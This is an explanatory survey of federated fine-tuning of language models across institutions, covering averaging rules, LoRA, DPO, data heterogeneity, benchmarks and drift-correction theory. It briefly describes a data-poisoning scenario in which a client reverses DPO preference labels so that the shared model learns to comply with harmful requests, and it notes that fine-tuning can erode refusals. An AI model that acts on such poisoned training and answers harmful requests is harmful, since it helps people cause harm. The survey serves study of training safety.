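# Cross-institution fine-tuning of language models on mismatched data: effects on accuracy, instruction following and safety

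## How institutions fine-tune a model together, and how the result is judged

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular kind of work better. In federated fine-tuning, several organisations fine-tune one large language model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. For example, a hospital, a bank and a software firm might want a shared assistant. The hospital holds discharge letters and clinicians' questions, the bank holds customer correspondence and compliance notes, and the firm holds code and support tickets. Each has too few good examples to train well alone, and none may give its records to the others. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, cite legal limits such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a reason pooling the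 data is often impractical.

The method was developed for mobile phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without uploading that data. They called each participating device a client, a term that now also covers institutions. They expected far more clients than examples per client, whereas a group of hospitals and banks has few clients with a lot of data each.

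### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and a server coordinates them. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, a software framework for federated fine-tuning of language models, break the round into four steps:

1. The server sends the current model, with parameters $w_t$, to the clients that take part in round $t$.
2. Each client $k$ trains its copy on its own data. At every step it takes a small batch of examples, computes which change in the parameters would lower the error on them, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction.
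3. Each client sends its changed parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the participating clients. If the hospital has 6,000 examples, the bank 3,000 and the software firm 1,000, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A parameter with values 0.20, 0.50 and −0.10 in the three copies becomes 0.12 + 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.26.

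The amount of local training is a separate choice. McMahan and colleagues let each client make a set number of passes over its data, so the hospital would take six times as many steps as the software firm and also count six times as much in the average. Ye and colleagues give every client ten steps per round, however much data it has. If each client took one step using all its data, the weighted average would equal one step of ordinary training on the clients' combined data. Taking several local steps reduces communication but also lets the copies move apart, which the theory of client drift explains.

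### What the clients send

A model with billions of parameters is expensive to train and slow to transmit, so most federated work on language models uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add a small trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 have 65,536 together. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the original.

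Clients then send only the $B$ and $A$ matrices. In one configuration that Ye and colleagues describe, these contain 4.194 million of the model's 6,738 million parameters, or 0.06%. No prompt, answer or record leaves the client. The company Sherpa.ai acknowledges in its healthcare and finance benchmark, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), that this does not formally guarantee privacy, because parameter changes can leak information about the data behind them. For example, McMahan and colleagues note that in a model that works from word counts, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. The server also cannot see what clients ask the model or what it answers, which affects who can check the joint model.

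LoRA also introduces its own error, because the server usually averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. For example, if $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, one client might reach $B = 3$, $A = 1$ and another $B = 1$, $A = 3$. Each client's correction is 3, but the server averages to $B = 2$, $A = 2$, which gives a correction of 4. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CFLoRA* that this error grows as clients' data become more different, and that it may grow with the number of local steps. One remedy is to keep $A$ fixed and train only $B$. Ma and colleagues instead pair each column of $B$ with the matching row of $A$ and train only one of the two in any round, which makes the average exact while still training both matrices.

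### What the clients train on

The server does the same work whatever the clients are teaching the model, but the loss, which is the number local training is designed to minimize, changes with the task. Two losses recur in this literature.

Instruction tuning uses pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss measures how improbable the model finds each token of the good response, given the instruction and the tokens before it:

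$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}} = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, and about 2.3 if the model gives it probability 0.1. The sum covers only the tokens in the response, so the model learns to answer instructions rather than write them.

Many responses to an instruction are acceptable, though, and people find it easier to say which of two is better than to write an ideal one. The older way of using such judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model that scores responses. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for straying from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best solution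 to the penalised problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the instruction. A common model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The extra term therefore cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the language model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and its reference. Let $s(y)$ stand for the change that training has made to the log-probability of a response:

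$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss on one pair of responses, which training averages over all pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

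Ye and colleagues chose DPO for federated training because it takes one stage instead of two and is more stable, which matters because restarting a failed run across many institutions is costly. Their example of a training pair is a request for bomb-making instructions, with a refusal as the preferred response and compliance as the rejected one. DPO trains the model toward whichever response is labeled as preferred, so a client that reversed the labels would train its copy to comply.

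### How clients' data differ

McMahan and colleagues define the even case as one where the examples are dealt out to clients at random, so that the average loss on any client's share equals, in expectation, the average loss on all the examples. Statisticians call such data IID, for independent and identically distributed. When this condition fails, the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous, and a client's own loss can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of the loss across all clients.

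The hospital, the bank and the software firm differ in domain. They may also differ in language, if the hospital is in France and the bank in England, and in style, since a clinician's shorthand differs from a letter to a customer. The quantity and quality of their data differ too. One has had experts check every answer, while another has exported old tickets unedited. Their preferences can conflict, as when the bank wants short, cautious replies and the software firm wants long ones. A client's records may also contain unsafe material, such as answers that help with a harmful request, by accident or because someone put it there deliberately.

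These differences tend to occur together. Among the datasets that Ye and colleagues use, responses average 3 tokens in the financial set, where the model only has to name a sentiment, and 181 tokens in the mathematical one. An experiment that gives one client finance and another mathematics therefore also varies answer length. Unsafe content needs particular care because it can cause harm even without any mismatch. If all three institutions had the same small share of harmful answers in their records, their data would be IID, but the joint model might still learn to give such answers.

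### Setting the mismatch with alpha

Researchers seldom have access to real institutions' records, so they take a public dataset and split it unevenly on purpose. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, turned it into an adjustable dial for sorted images. For each client they draw the shares $q$ of the different classes from

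$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ holds the classes' shares in the whole population and $\alpha$ is a positive number. When $\alpha$ is very large, every client gets the same mixture. As it approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. Smaller alpha means a more uneven split.

Values of alpha from different papers are not directly comparable. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws each client's mix of classes from $\text{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which multiplies alpha by one for each of the $K$ classes, whereas Hsu and colleagues multiply it by the class's share. With ten equally common classes and alpha at 0.5, the standard deviation of a class's share across clients is about 24 percentage points under the formula of Hsu and colleagues and about 12 under that of *Rethinking LoRA*. Papers also label the same value differently.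 *Rethinking LoRA* describes 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, while *FedSDR* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) labels 0.1 high, 0.5 medium and 1.0 low. Sherpa.ai chose 0.7 for one dataset and 1.0 for three others because those values already produce a noticeable mismatch.

Text poses a more basic difficulty because instructions and answers mostly don't come with classes, as images of cats and lorries do, so the experimenter has to choose something to count as a class. *Rethinking LoRA* uses the type of mathematical question. For its medical examination questions, the Sherpa.ai benchmark uses the letter of the correct option, so one simulated hospital has more questions whose answer is A and another has more whose answer is C. This makes the data statistically heterogeneous, but it is very unlike the difference between a cancer clinic and a children's ward. Giving each client a different dataset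 comes closer to that kind of difference. Ren and colleagues do this with five datasets (finance, mathematics, code, medicine and general instructions), but the degree of mismatch can then no longer be adjusted with a single setting.

### Client drift and data drift

Client drift is the divergence of the clients' copies of the model during a training round. Each copy trains on its own client's data and moves away from what would suit all the clients. Ren and colleagues describe this as a divergence of optimisation paths. It can happen even when no client's data change, and it requires more than one client.

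Data drift is change in a client's data over time, for example when a hospital opens a new department or a bank rewrites its products after a change in the law. It can also affect an institution that trains alone. McMahan and colleagues assumed that each client's dataset was fixed and set changing data aside as a separate practical problem. Most later experiments have also assumed fixed datasets.

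### What the tests measure

Task accuracy is the share of held-out questions that the model answers correctly. The questions might involve identifying the sentiment of a financial headline or choosing the right option in a medical examination. Institutions care about this measure first, and for closed questions it is the easiest to compute. It gives little information about the model's behavior outside the task.

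The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the humanities, social sciences, sciences and professions. The test set contains about 14,000 questions, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing how fine-tuning affects safety. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. A drop in a model's MMLU score after fine-tuning on other material is a common sign of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data.

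Measuring instruction following requires open-ended answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning and roleplay. Another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. The scores depend on which model is the judge, so scores from studies with different judges should not be ranked together.

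IFEval uses short programs instead of a judge to check whether answers follow instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes about 500 prompts built from 25 types of verifiable instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. The test yields four scores. A score per prompt gives credit only if the answer meets every instruction in the prompt, while a score per instruction counts each one separately. Each comes in a strict version and a loose one that allows additions such as an opening pleasantry. Some studies average all four, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) does, and others report only one, so an "IFEval score" can mean different things. The test doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, so a useless answer can pass if it has the required length and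 keywords.

Many studies measure safety with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers. Both rates depend on how the evaluator recognises a refusal. A program that looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot assist" will count gibberish as a successful attack, so a model too damaged to write coherent text can be wrongly rated as dangerous.

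A model that refused every request would score perfectly on AdvBench. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this problem with safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. If a method preserves refusals on AdvBench but makes the model start to refuse safe requests, that is a serious defect for a hospital whose staff ask about overdoses every day.

### Which comparison isolates which cause

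If the joint model refuses fewer harmful requests than the model the three institutions started from, a single score cannot show why. The cause could be the mismatch between their data, harmful answers in the records, or fine-tuning itself, which might have weakened refusals even if any one institution had trained alone.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three ways to fine-tune a model: on one client's data alone, on all clients' data in one place, and through federated training. The first two serve as the local and pooled baselines. The full set of comparisons also includes the starting model and a federated run on evenly split data.

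| Comparison | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|
| Starting model and local baseline | Fine-tuning on one client's data, whatever they contain |
| Local baseline and federated model, on that client's own test | What the client gains or loses by joining; a loss is negative transfer |
| Starting model and pooled baseline | Fine-tuning on everybody's data, with no federation |
| Pooled baseline and federated model on an even split | Local training and averaging, with no mismatch |
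| Federated model on an even split and on an uneven split | Heterogeneity |

If $S$ is the score on one test, the total loss from start to finish breaks up as follows:

$$S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{uneven}} = (S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{pooled}}) + (S_{\text{pooled}} - S_{\text{even}}) + (S_{\text{even}} - S_{\text{uneven}})$$

Only the last bracket isolates the effect of heterogeneity, and only if the two runs use the same records, number and size of clients, and training settings. The last bracket includes any extra error from averaging LoRA matrices separately, which an exact averaging method would remove. The first bracket combines the effect of the data's content with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Separating these effects requires another pooled run, with the suspect records replaced by harmless ones.

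Many published designs do not go this far. Sherpa.ai compares single-institution, pooled and federated training, but its federated runs all use the uneven split, so the gap between pooled and federated scores combines the loss from federating with the loss from mismatched data. The runs also differ in length because each version trains for four passes over its data, so an institution with a fifth of the examples takes about a fifth as many training steps as the pooled run. The single-institution figure is a mean over five institutions, which can hide one that would have done better alone.

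In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave four clients 5,000 examples each, with one client holding general instructions, one mathematics, one code and one finance. They trained one model on each client's data alone and another by federated training across all four. Comparing the federated model with the local ones can reveal negative transfer. Attributing a loss to heterogeneity would require one more federated run, with the same 20,000 examples shuffled and divided equally among the clients. Repeating runs also matters because a Dirichlet split is random. Hsu and colleagues averaged five runs on different splits for every setting.

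A real consortium cannot make most of these comparisons, because both the pooled baseline and the even split require gathering the records in one place, which the institutions are not allowed to do. The hospital can compare the joint model with the starting model and with one it trained alone to find out whether joining left it with a worse model. To find out why, it has to rely on simulations with public data, which are useful only insofar as they resemble its own case.

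## Theory: how local training pulls a shared model off course

Client drift occurs even with two clients and a model that has a single parameter $x$, a case simple enough to check by hand.

### Two clients and one parameter

Let client $i$ have the loss

$$f_i(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_i\,(x - c_i)^2$$

The loss is lowest at $c_i$, and the curvature $a_i$ determines how steeply it rises from there. The first client has $a=1$ and $c=0$, and the second has $a=9$ and $c=10$. They hold equal amounts of data, so the joint loss is the plain average of their losses. Its slope is zero where $1\cdot(x-0) + 9\cdot(x-10) = 0$, which gives a joint optimum of 9. This is close to the second client's optimum because that client's loss rises nine times as steeply.

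A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks a client's distance from $c_i$ by the factor $1-\eta a_i$. After $H$ local steps the client has therefore moved by

$$w_i\,(c_i - x), \qquad w_i = 1-(1-\eta a_i)^H$$

The server's average stops changing once the two movements cancel, at

$$x_{\text{FedAvg}} = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and one local step, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the same ratio as the curvatures, so FedAvg settles at the joint optimum of 9. With ten local steps, the weights are 0.651 and almost exactly 1, and FedAvg settles at about 6.06. The second client gets close to 10 within a step or two and then barely moves, while the first keeps moving toward 0. As the number of steps grows, both weights approach 1 and the result approaches 5, the midpoint between the clients' own optima. The joint loss is 22.5 at 9, 44.2 at 6.06 and 62.5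 at 5.

*FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) derives the same kind of formula for least-squares problems with any number of clients and parameters. It assumes that every client uses all its data at every step, so the error does not come from random sampling. Lowering the learning rate reduces the error but does not eliminate it. At a rate of 0.01, ten local steps lead to 8.65. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves for a distributed regression problem that any small constant rate leaves some error if clients take more than one local step.

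The formula also shows that, in this example, drift does lasting harm only if the two clients' losses differ in both optimum and curvature. If the clients share an optimum, FedAvg finds it. If their curvatures are equal, their weights are equal too, and FedAvg ends at the joint optimum however far apart the clients' own optima are.

Unequal amounts of training can also displace the shared model. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) analyses quadratic losses like these with a different number of local steps at each client. Suppose both curvatures are 1, but the client at 10 has six times as much data and takes six times as many steps as the client at 0. The joint optimum, weighted by data, is 8.57, but FedAvg settles at 9.66 because the extra steps add to the influence the larger client already has from its extra data. The same happens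 whenever clients with unequal amounts of data make a set number of passes over their records.

How much drift slows training depends on how strongly the clients disagree at the joint optimum, where their gradients cancel without being zero (+9 and −9 in the example). *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) bounds this disagreement by a constant $G$ and proves that, with two or more local steps, there are losses for which the error after $R$ rounds is at least proportional to $G^2/R^2$, even if all clients take part in every round. Reducing the error a hundredfold then takes ten times as many rounds.

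A shared model can miss the lowest training loss and still come close to the true parameters. In the simulations in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021), both methods missed the optimum of the joint training loss but estimated the true parameters almost as accurately as centralised training did. In those simulations, the same true parameters applied to every client. That assumption may be reasonable for medical facts in two hospitals' records, but it fits badly when a bank wants short replies and a software firm wants long ones.

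### FedProx: a penalty on distance

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, propose FedProx, which penalises a client for moving away from $x_t$, the model that the server sent out for the round:

$$\min_x \; f_i(x) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,(x - x_t)^2$$

A client that solves this problem exactly moves the fraction $a_i/(a_i+\mu)$ of the way to its own optimum, and these fractions replace $w_i$ in the formula. The example then settles at 6.43 for $\mu=1$, 8.39 for $\mu=10$ and 8.93 for $\mu=100$. Pathak and Wainwright prove that FedProx, too, generally does not reach the joint optimum unless the clients share the same optimum.

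A strong penalty slows training. At $\mu=100$ the example needs about 15 rounds to halve the distance to its final value, whereas FedAvg with one local step halves it every round and ends at exactly 9. FedProx is more useful when clients have to take many steps between rounds. With ten gradient steps and $\mu=1$ it settles at 6.68, compared with 6.06 for FedAvg. FedProx sends no extra data, but someone has to choose $\mu$. In the convex experiments of *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021), a fixed penalty quickly led to a suboptimal model, while increasing the penalty during training took longer but produced a better one.

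The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the clients' gradients are, on average, at most $B$ times as large as the joint gradient. This assumption fails near the optimum, where the joint gradient approaches zero but the clients' gradients do not. In the example, $B^2$ rises from 7.8 at $x=8$ to 354 at $x=8.9$. The theorem therefore covers only points where the joint gradient is above a chosen threshold, and a lower threshold requires a stronger penalty. Li and colleagues also state that their convergence rates are no better than those of distributed training without local steps.

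FedProx's experimental results look stronger than its theory. In highly heterogeneous networks, its test accuracy averaged 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's. However, 90% of the selected devices in those networks failed to finish their local training in time. FedProx used their partial work, while FedAvg discarded it, so the penalty cannot account for the whole gain. On evenly split data, the penalty could slow training.

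### SCAFFOLD: a correction to each gradient

SCAFFOLD tries to remove the cause of the drift. Each client stores an estimate $q_i$ of its own recent gradient, the server keeps the average $\bar q$ of these estimates, and every local step uses the difference between them:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\big(\nabla f_i(x) - q_i + \bar q\big)$$

The client corrects its gradient by subtracting the typical gradient on its own data and adding the typical gradient across all clients' data. At the joint optimum of the example, the ideal correction is −9 for the first client and +9 for the second. Both corrected gradients are then zero, so neither client moves, however many steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction in the same way for any number of clients.

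The clients have to learn these corrections. Suppose the model and all estimates start at 0, and each client takes ten steps per round. The first round is plain FedAvg. The first client stays at 0, the second moves to 10, and their average is 5. The average gradient during those steps is 0 for the first client and −10 for the second, so $\bar q$ is −5. In the second round, the first client's correction is −5, which exactly offsets its pull toward 0, so it stays at 5. The second client's correction is +5, which stops it at 9.44 instead of 10. The new average is 7.22.

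| After round | FedAvg, 1 step | FedAvg, 10 steps | FedProx ($\mu=1$), 10 steps | SCAFFOLD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 5.87 | 5.97 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 7.88 | 6.02 | 6.45 | 8.21 |
| 4 | 8.44 | 6.05 | 6.61 | 8.65 |
| Limit | 9 | 6.06 | 6.68 | 9 |

In this example, SCAFFOLD does only slightly better than one-step FedAvg, although its clients do ten times as much computing. This agrees with Karimireddy and colleagues' proof that, for quadratic losses, extra local steps reduce communication only to the extent that clients' curvatures are similar. Their rule of thumb for the useful number of local steps is the largest curvature divided by the largest deviation from the average curvature, which is about two here.

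The method requires every client to keep its estimate from one round to the next, which is easier for a hospital than for a phone that may never rejoin the training. It also doubles traffic in both directions, because each message contains the corrections as well as the model. Its stability depends on the learning rate and on how $q_i$ is updated. The table uses the average gradient over the round, which takes less computation than the alternative, the gradient at the start of the round. With the same settings, the alternative makes the example swing ever more widely around 9. The general convergence theorem avoids this instability by requiring a learning rate of about 0.0001 here, a thousandth of the one in the table.

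Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the methods on images of handwritten characters, with 100 clients and a simple linear classifier. When the data were sorted by character, FedAvg needed 258 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with one local pass per round, and more than 1,000 with twenty. SCAFFOLD needed 77 and 266 rounds, respectively. FedProx, with its penalty fixed at 1, did not reach 50% within 1,000 rounds, though Karimireddy and colleagues note that tuning the penalty could help. When the data were evenly split, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD both needed four rounds with twenty passes, so local training was much less efficient on mismatched data.

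All these methods average models or gradients, so the server never receives the curvatures. If the two clients instead sent $a_i$ and $a_i c_i$, the server could compute $(0+90)/(1+9)=9$ in a single round. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (2026) does this for linear models and matches pooled training at every level of heterogeneity tested, but a language model's loss has no such compact summary.

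### Averaging the two LoRA factors

Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately can erase a correction on which the clients agree completely. If one client learns $B=A=1$ and the other learns $B=A=-1$, both have the correction $BA=1$, but the averages of $B$ and $A$ are both 0, so the joint correction is also 0.

For $N$ equally weighted clients, the error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)$$

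where $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ are the averages. The error is a product of two deviations, so it is small while the clients stay close together and grows roughly with the square of their distance once they drift apart. It vanishes if all clients share one of the factors, which is why freezing $A$ works. The complete cancellation above is an extreme case, since clients normally start each round from the same factors.

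A server can avoid the error by averaging the products directly. If it places the clients' $B$ matrices side by side and stacks their weighted $A$ matrices vertically, the product of the two combined matrices is exactly the average correction. However, its rank can be as large as the sum of the clients' ranks. *SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the result back to a fixed rank by keeping only its strongest components. It also gives each client a second, private LoRA module that the server never averages.

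*ILoRA* (Zhou and Shang, 2025) combines exact averaging with SCAFFOLD. All clients derive their first $B$ and $A$ from a QR decomposition of the pretrained weights, so that they start in compatible directions. The server stacks the clients' factors, applies QR again to the combined update and sends each client as many columns and rows as its rank allows. Clients then apply SCAFFOLD's gradient corrections to $B$ and $A$ separately. Truncating a QR decomposition does not generally give the best approximation of a given rank, and the convergence proof assumes that every client's directions lie within those the server keeps. The method was tested on image and text classifiers. On one image dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 85.2% with separate averaging, 86.7% with ILoRA without the gradient corrections and 87.5% with them.

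### FedGaLore: update space and optimizer state

*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* attributes LoRA's trouble with uneven data to two mismatches and proposes a method called FedGaLore against both.

The update-space mismatch arises because each client's correction has rank $r$, while their average usually has a higher rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the corrections of rank 8 form a curved surface with 65,472 dimensions in a space of 16.8 million, and an average of points on this surface almost always lies off it. The paper argues that the average can then leave the region in which training is stable, even if every client stayed inside. In an experiment that blended models clients had trained on unevenly split images of digits, the loss rose more between two LoRA models than between two fully fine-tuned ones. The geometry makes this explanation plausible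 but doesn't prove it, because leaving the surface is not harmful in itself. Full fine-tuning isn't confined to such a surface, and it was the most robust method in the paper's text and image classification tests.

The optimizer-state mismatch arises with AdamW, the usual training algorithm for LoRA. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. It divides each step by roughly the square root of $v$. If one client has $v=1$ and another has $v=0.01$, the same gradient moves the second client's parameters ten times as far. Most federated LoRA methods combine the clients' parameters but not these running averages.

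A theorem bounds how far a client can stray, with high probability, from the path that centralised training would take from the same starting point. For AdamW the bound includes a term for the mismatch in $v$:

$$\eta\,\frac{G_{\max} B_v}{(1-\beta_2)\,\epsilon^{3/2}}$$

Here $G_{\max}$ is the largest gradient a client can have, $B_v$ is the largest error in $v$ at the start of a round, $\beta_2$ determines how slowly $v$ changes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Plain gradient descent has no such term. With the common settings $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the factor multiplying $\eta G_{\max} B_v$ is $10^{15}$, so the bound helps identify a source of divergence but is too loose to predict its size.

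In FedGaLore, each client computes the full gradient of a weight matrix, projects it onto a few directions and updates those directions as training proceeds, so the form of the correction is not fixed in advance. Clients upload a compressed copy of $v$ with their model changes. The server extracts what the copies have in common and sends it back as the starting value for the next round.

The language-model test measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after four clients trained Llama-2-7B on mathematical questions. FedGaLore scored 44.9% with an even split of the data and 41.9% with an uneven one. Averaging the LoRA factors separately gave 31.3% and 28.2%, and full fine-tuning of the same weight matrices gave 35.0% and 32.3%. FedGaLore was therefore more accurate on both splits, but the uneven split lowered its score by 3.0 points, about as much as the other methods'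 3.1 and 2.7. Without the shared $v$, it scored 41.7% and 38.5%, a drop of 3.2 points. Sharing $v$ made far more difference in image classification, where it reduced the drop on one set of clip art from 10.8 points to 3.7, so the evidence that these mismatches make models fragile is weaker for large language models.

### FedPA-LoRA: averaging the products

Exact averaging can make a client resume training from factors quite unlike those it had been training, a problem that Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026), in *FedPA-LoRA*, call initialization mismatch. It can happen when the server compresses an average correction into a pair of factors, because many pairs have the same product. For example, 1 is 1 × 1, but also −1 × −1 and 10 × 0.1. In their measurements, separate averaging had the largest averaging error but the smallest mismatch, while exact averaging followed by compression had a much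 smaller averaging error but the largest mismatch.

In FedPA-LoRA, clients never replace their factors. The server averages the products and finds the best approximation of the chosen rank without building the full matrix. Each client continues with its own $B_i$ and $A_i$ and adds a penalty to its loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert B_iA_i - B_gA_g\rVert^2$$

where $B_gA_g$ is the server's correction. This is the FedProx idea applied to the product, so clients at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) count as being in the same place. The convergence theorem shows that the gradients of the clients' penalised losses shrink as training continues. It does not show that the joint model reaches the pooled optimum.

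On five language-understanding tasks with ten clients, FedPA-LoRA averaged 91.5% accuracy, and the best competing method averaged 86.6%. Much of this advantage depends on each client keeping its own classifier head, the last layer that turns the model's output into a label, and using it in the test. With three clients on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the full method reached 90.6%, but only 87.1% without the private heads. Ordinary separate averaging and exact averaging with compression both scored 86.9%, so removing the averaging error did not improve accuracy by itself.

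FedPA-LoRA also came first in the generation tests, which had no private heads, with 46.7% on GSM8K and 41.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. The three GSM8K clients had evenly split data, so only the HumanEval experiment, in which six clients held different programming languages, tested generation on mismatched data.

### Why large pretrained models may drift less

The two-client example drifts because each client's gradient changes greatly as the client moves. With the original curvatures, ten local steps from 0 followed by averaging lead to 5.00, while ten steps on the joint loss lead to 8.99. Dividing both curvatures by 100 almost removes the drift, and the results become 0.432 and 0.440. When gradients barely change over the distance travelled, averaging only at the end gives nearly the same result as averaging after every step.

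Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, argue that large pretrained models are in this favourable position, and the paper's subtitle claims that a single communication round is enough for them. They compare one long round with $T$ rounds of $k$ local steps each, keeping the total number of steps the same. The difference between the two final models is at most

$$L\,\tau\,T k\,m\,\lVert w_0\rVert$$

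where $m$ is the number of clients and $\lVert w_0\rVert$ is the size of the starting parameters. The proof makes two assumptions. Gradients change by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and parameters never move further than a fraction $\tau$ of their initial size. It also leaves out the learning rates.

Wang and colleagues measured much smaller values of $L$ and $\tau$ in large models than in small ones. The large models also needed less training. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model took 5,625 steps in total, compared with 390,600 for a small image classifier. The researchers estimated $L$ from the gradients at the start and end of training, which gives an average change along the path, but the theorem needs the maximum.

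In their hardest test, ten clients had multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training data and ten others had open-ended instructions from the Wizard dataset. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model with LoRA raised its MMLU score from 46.2% to 47.4% after one round and 46.8% after three. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.69 to 3.26 after one round and 2.86 after three. A 2-billion-parameter model did worse on MMLU with one round (35.1%) than with three (37.7%), which fits the claim that larger models are better suited to one-round training.

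Full fine-tuning of the larger model on the same mixture lowered its MMLU score to 32.9% with three rounds and 29.8% with one. Both scores are far below the starting model's, so most of the loss cannot come from using fewer rounds. The lower score with one round fits the theory, since full fine-tuning moves the parameters further than LoRA does.

These results support the narrow claim that one round can replace three. They are less informative about mismatched data, because the bound compares two federated procedures with each other, not with pooled training. With unlimited local steps, the two-client example reaches 5 after one round and is still at 5 after three, although the optimum is 9. In the experiments, the three-round runs of the larger models already used 1,875 local steps per round. Wang and colleagues did not train on the pooled mixture or divide it evenly among the twenty clients,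 so the effect of the mismatch on performance remains unknown. They also suggest that a slower decay of the learning rate may have helped the single round on MT-Bench. A consortium that adopts a single round cannot benefit from SCAFFOLD, because its first round is the same as FedAvg's.

### Behavior outside the training loss

All these theorems describe how low the loss on the clients' training data gets, how quickly it falls, or how far one training path lies from another. If no client's data contain harmful requests, the loss is the same whether the model refuses or answers them. A method can therefore reach the joint optimum exactly and still change how the model responds to such requests.

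Correcting drift could make a model less safe. Suppose the two-client model starts at 0 and refuses harmful requests only while $x$ is below 7. FedAvg with ten local steps ends at 6.06, and the model still refuses. SCAFFOLD ends at 9, where the training loss is lower, and the model stops refusing. If the model instead started at 8 and refused only while $x$ was above 7, it would stop refusing under FedAvg and continue under SCAFFOLD. The training loss can't be used to tell which case applies.

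FedProx keeps clients close to the model at the start of the current round, whereas a different method would be needed to penalize distance from the original model. The FedProx reference moves every time the server averages, so the shared model can still drift far from the original. In the example, the model still moves from 0 to 8.93 with $\mu=100$, only more slowly.

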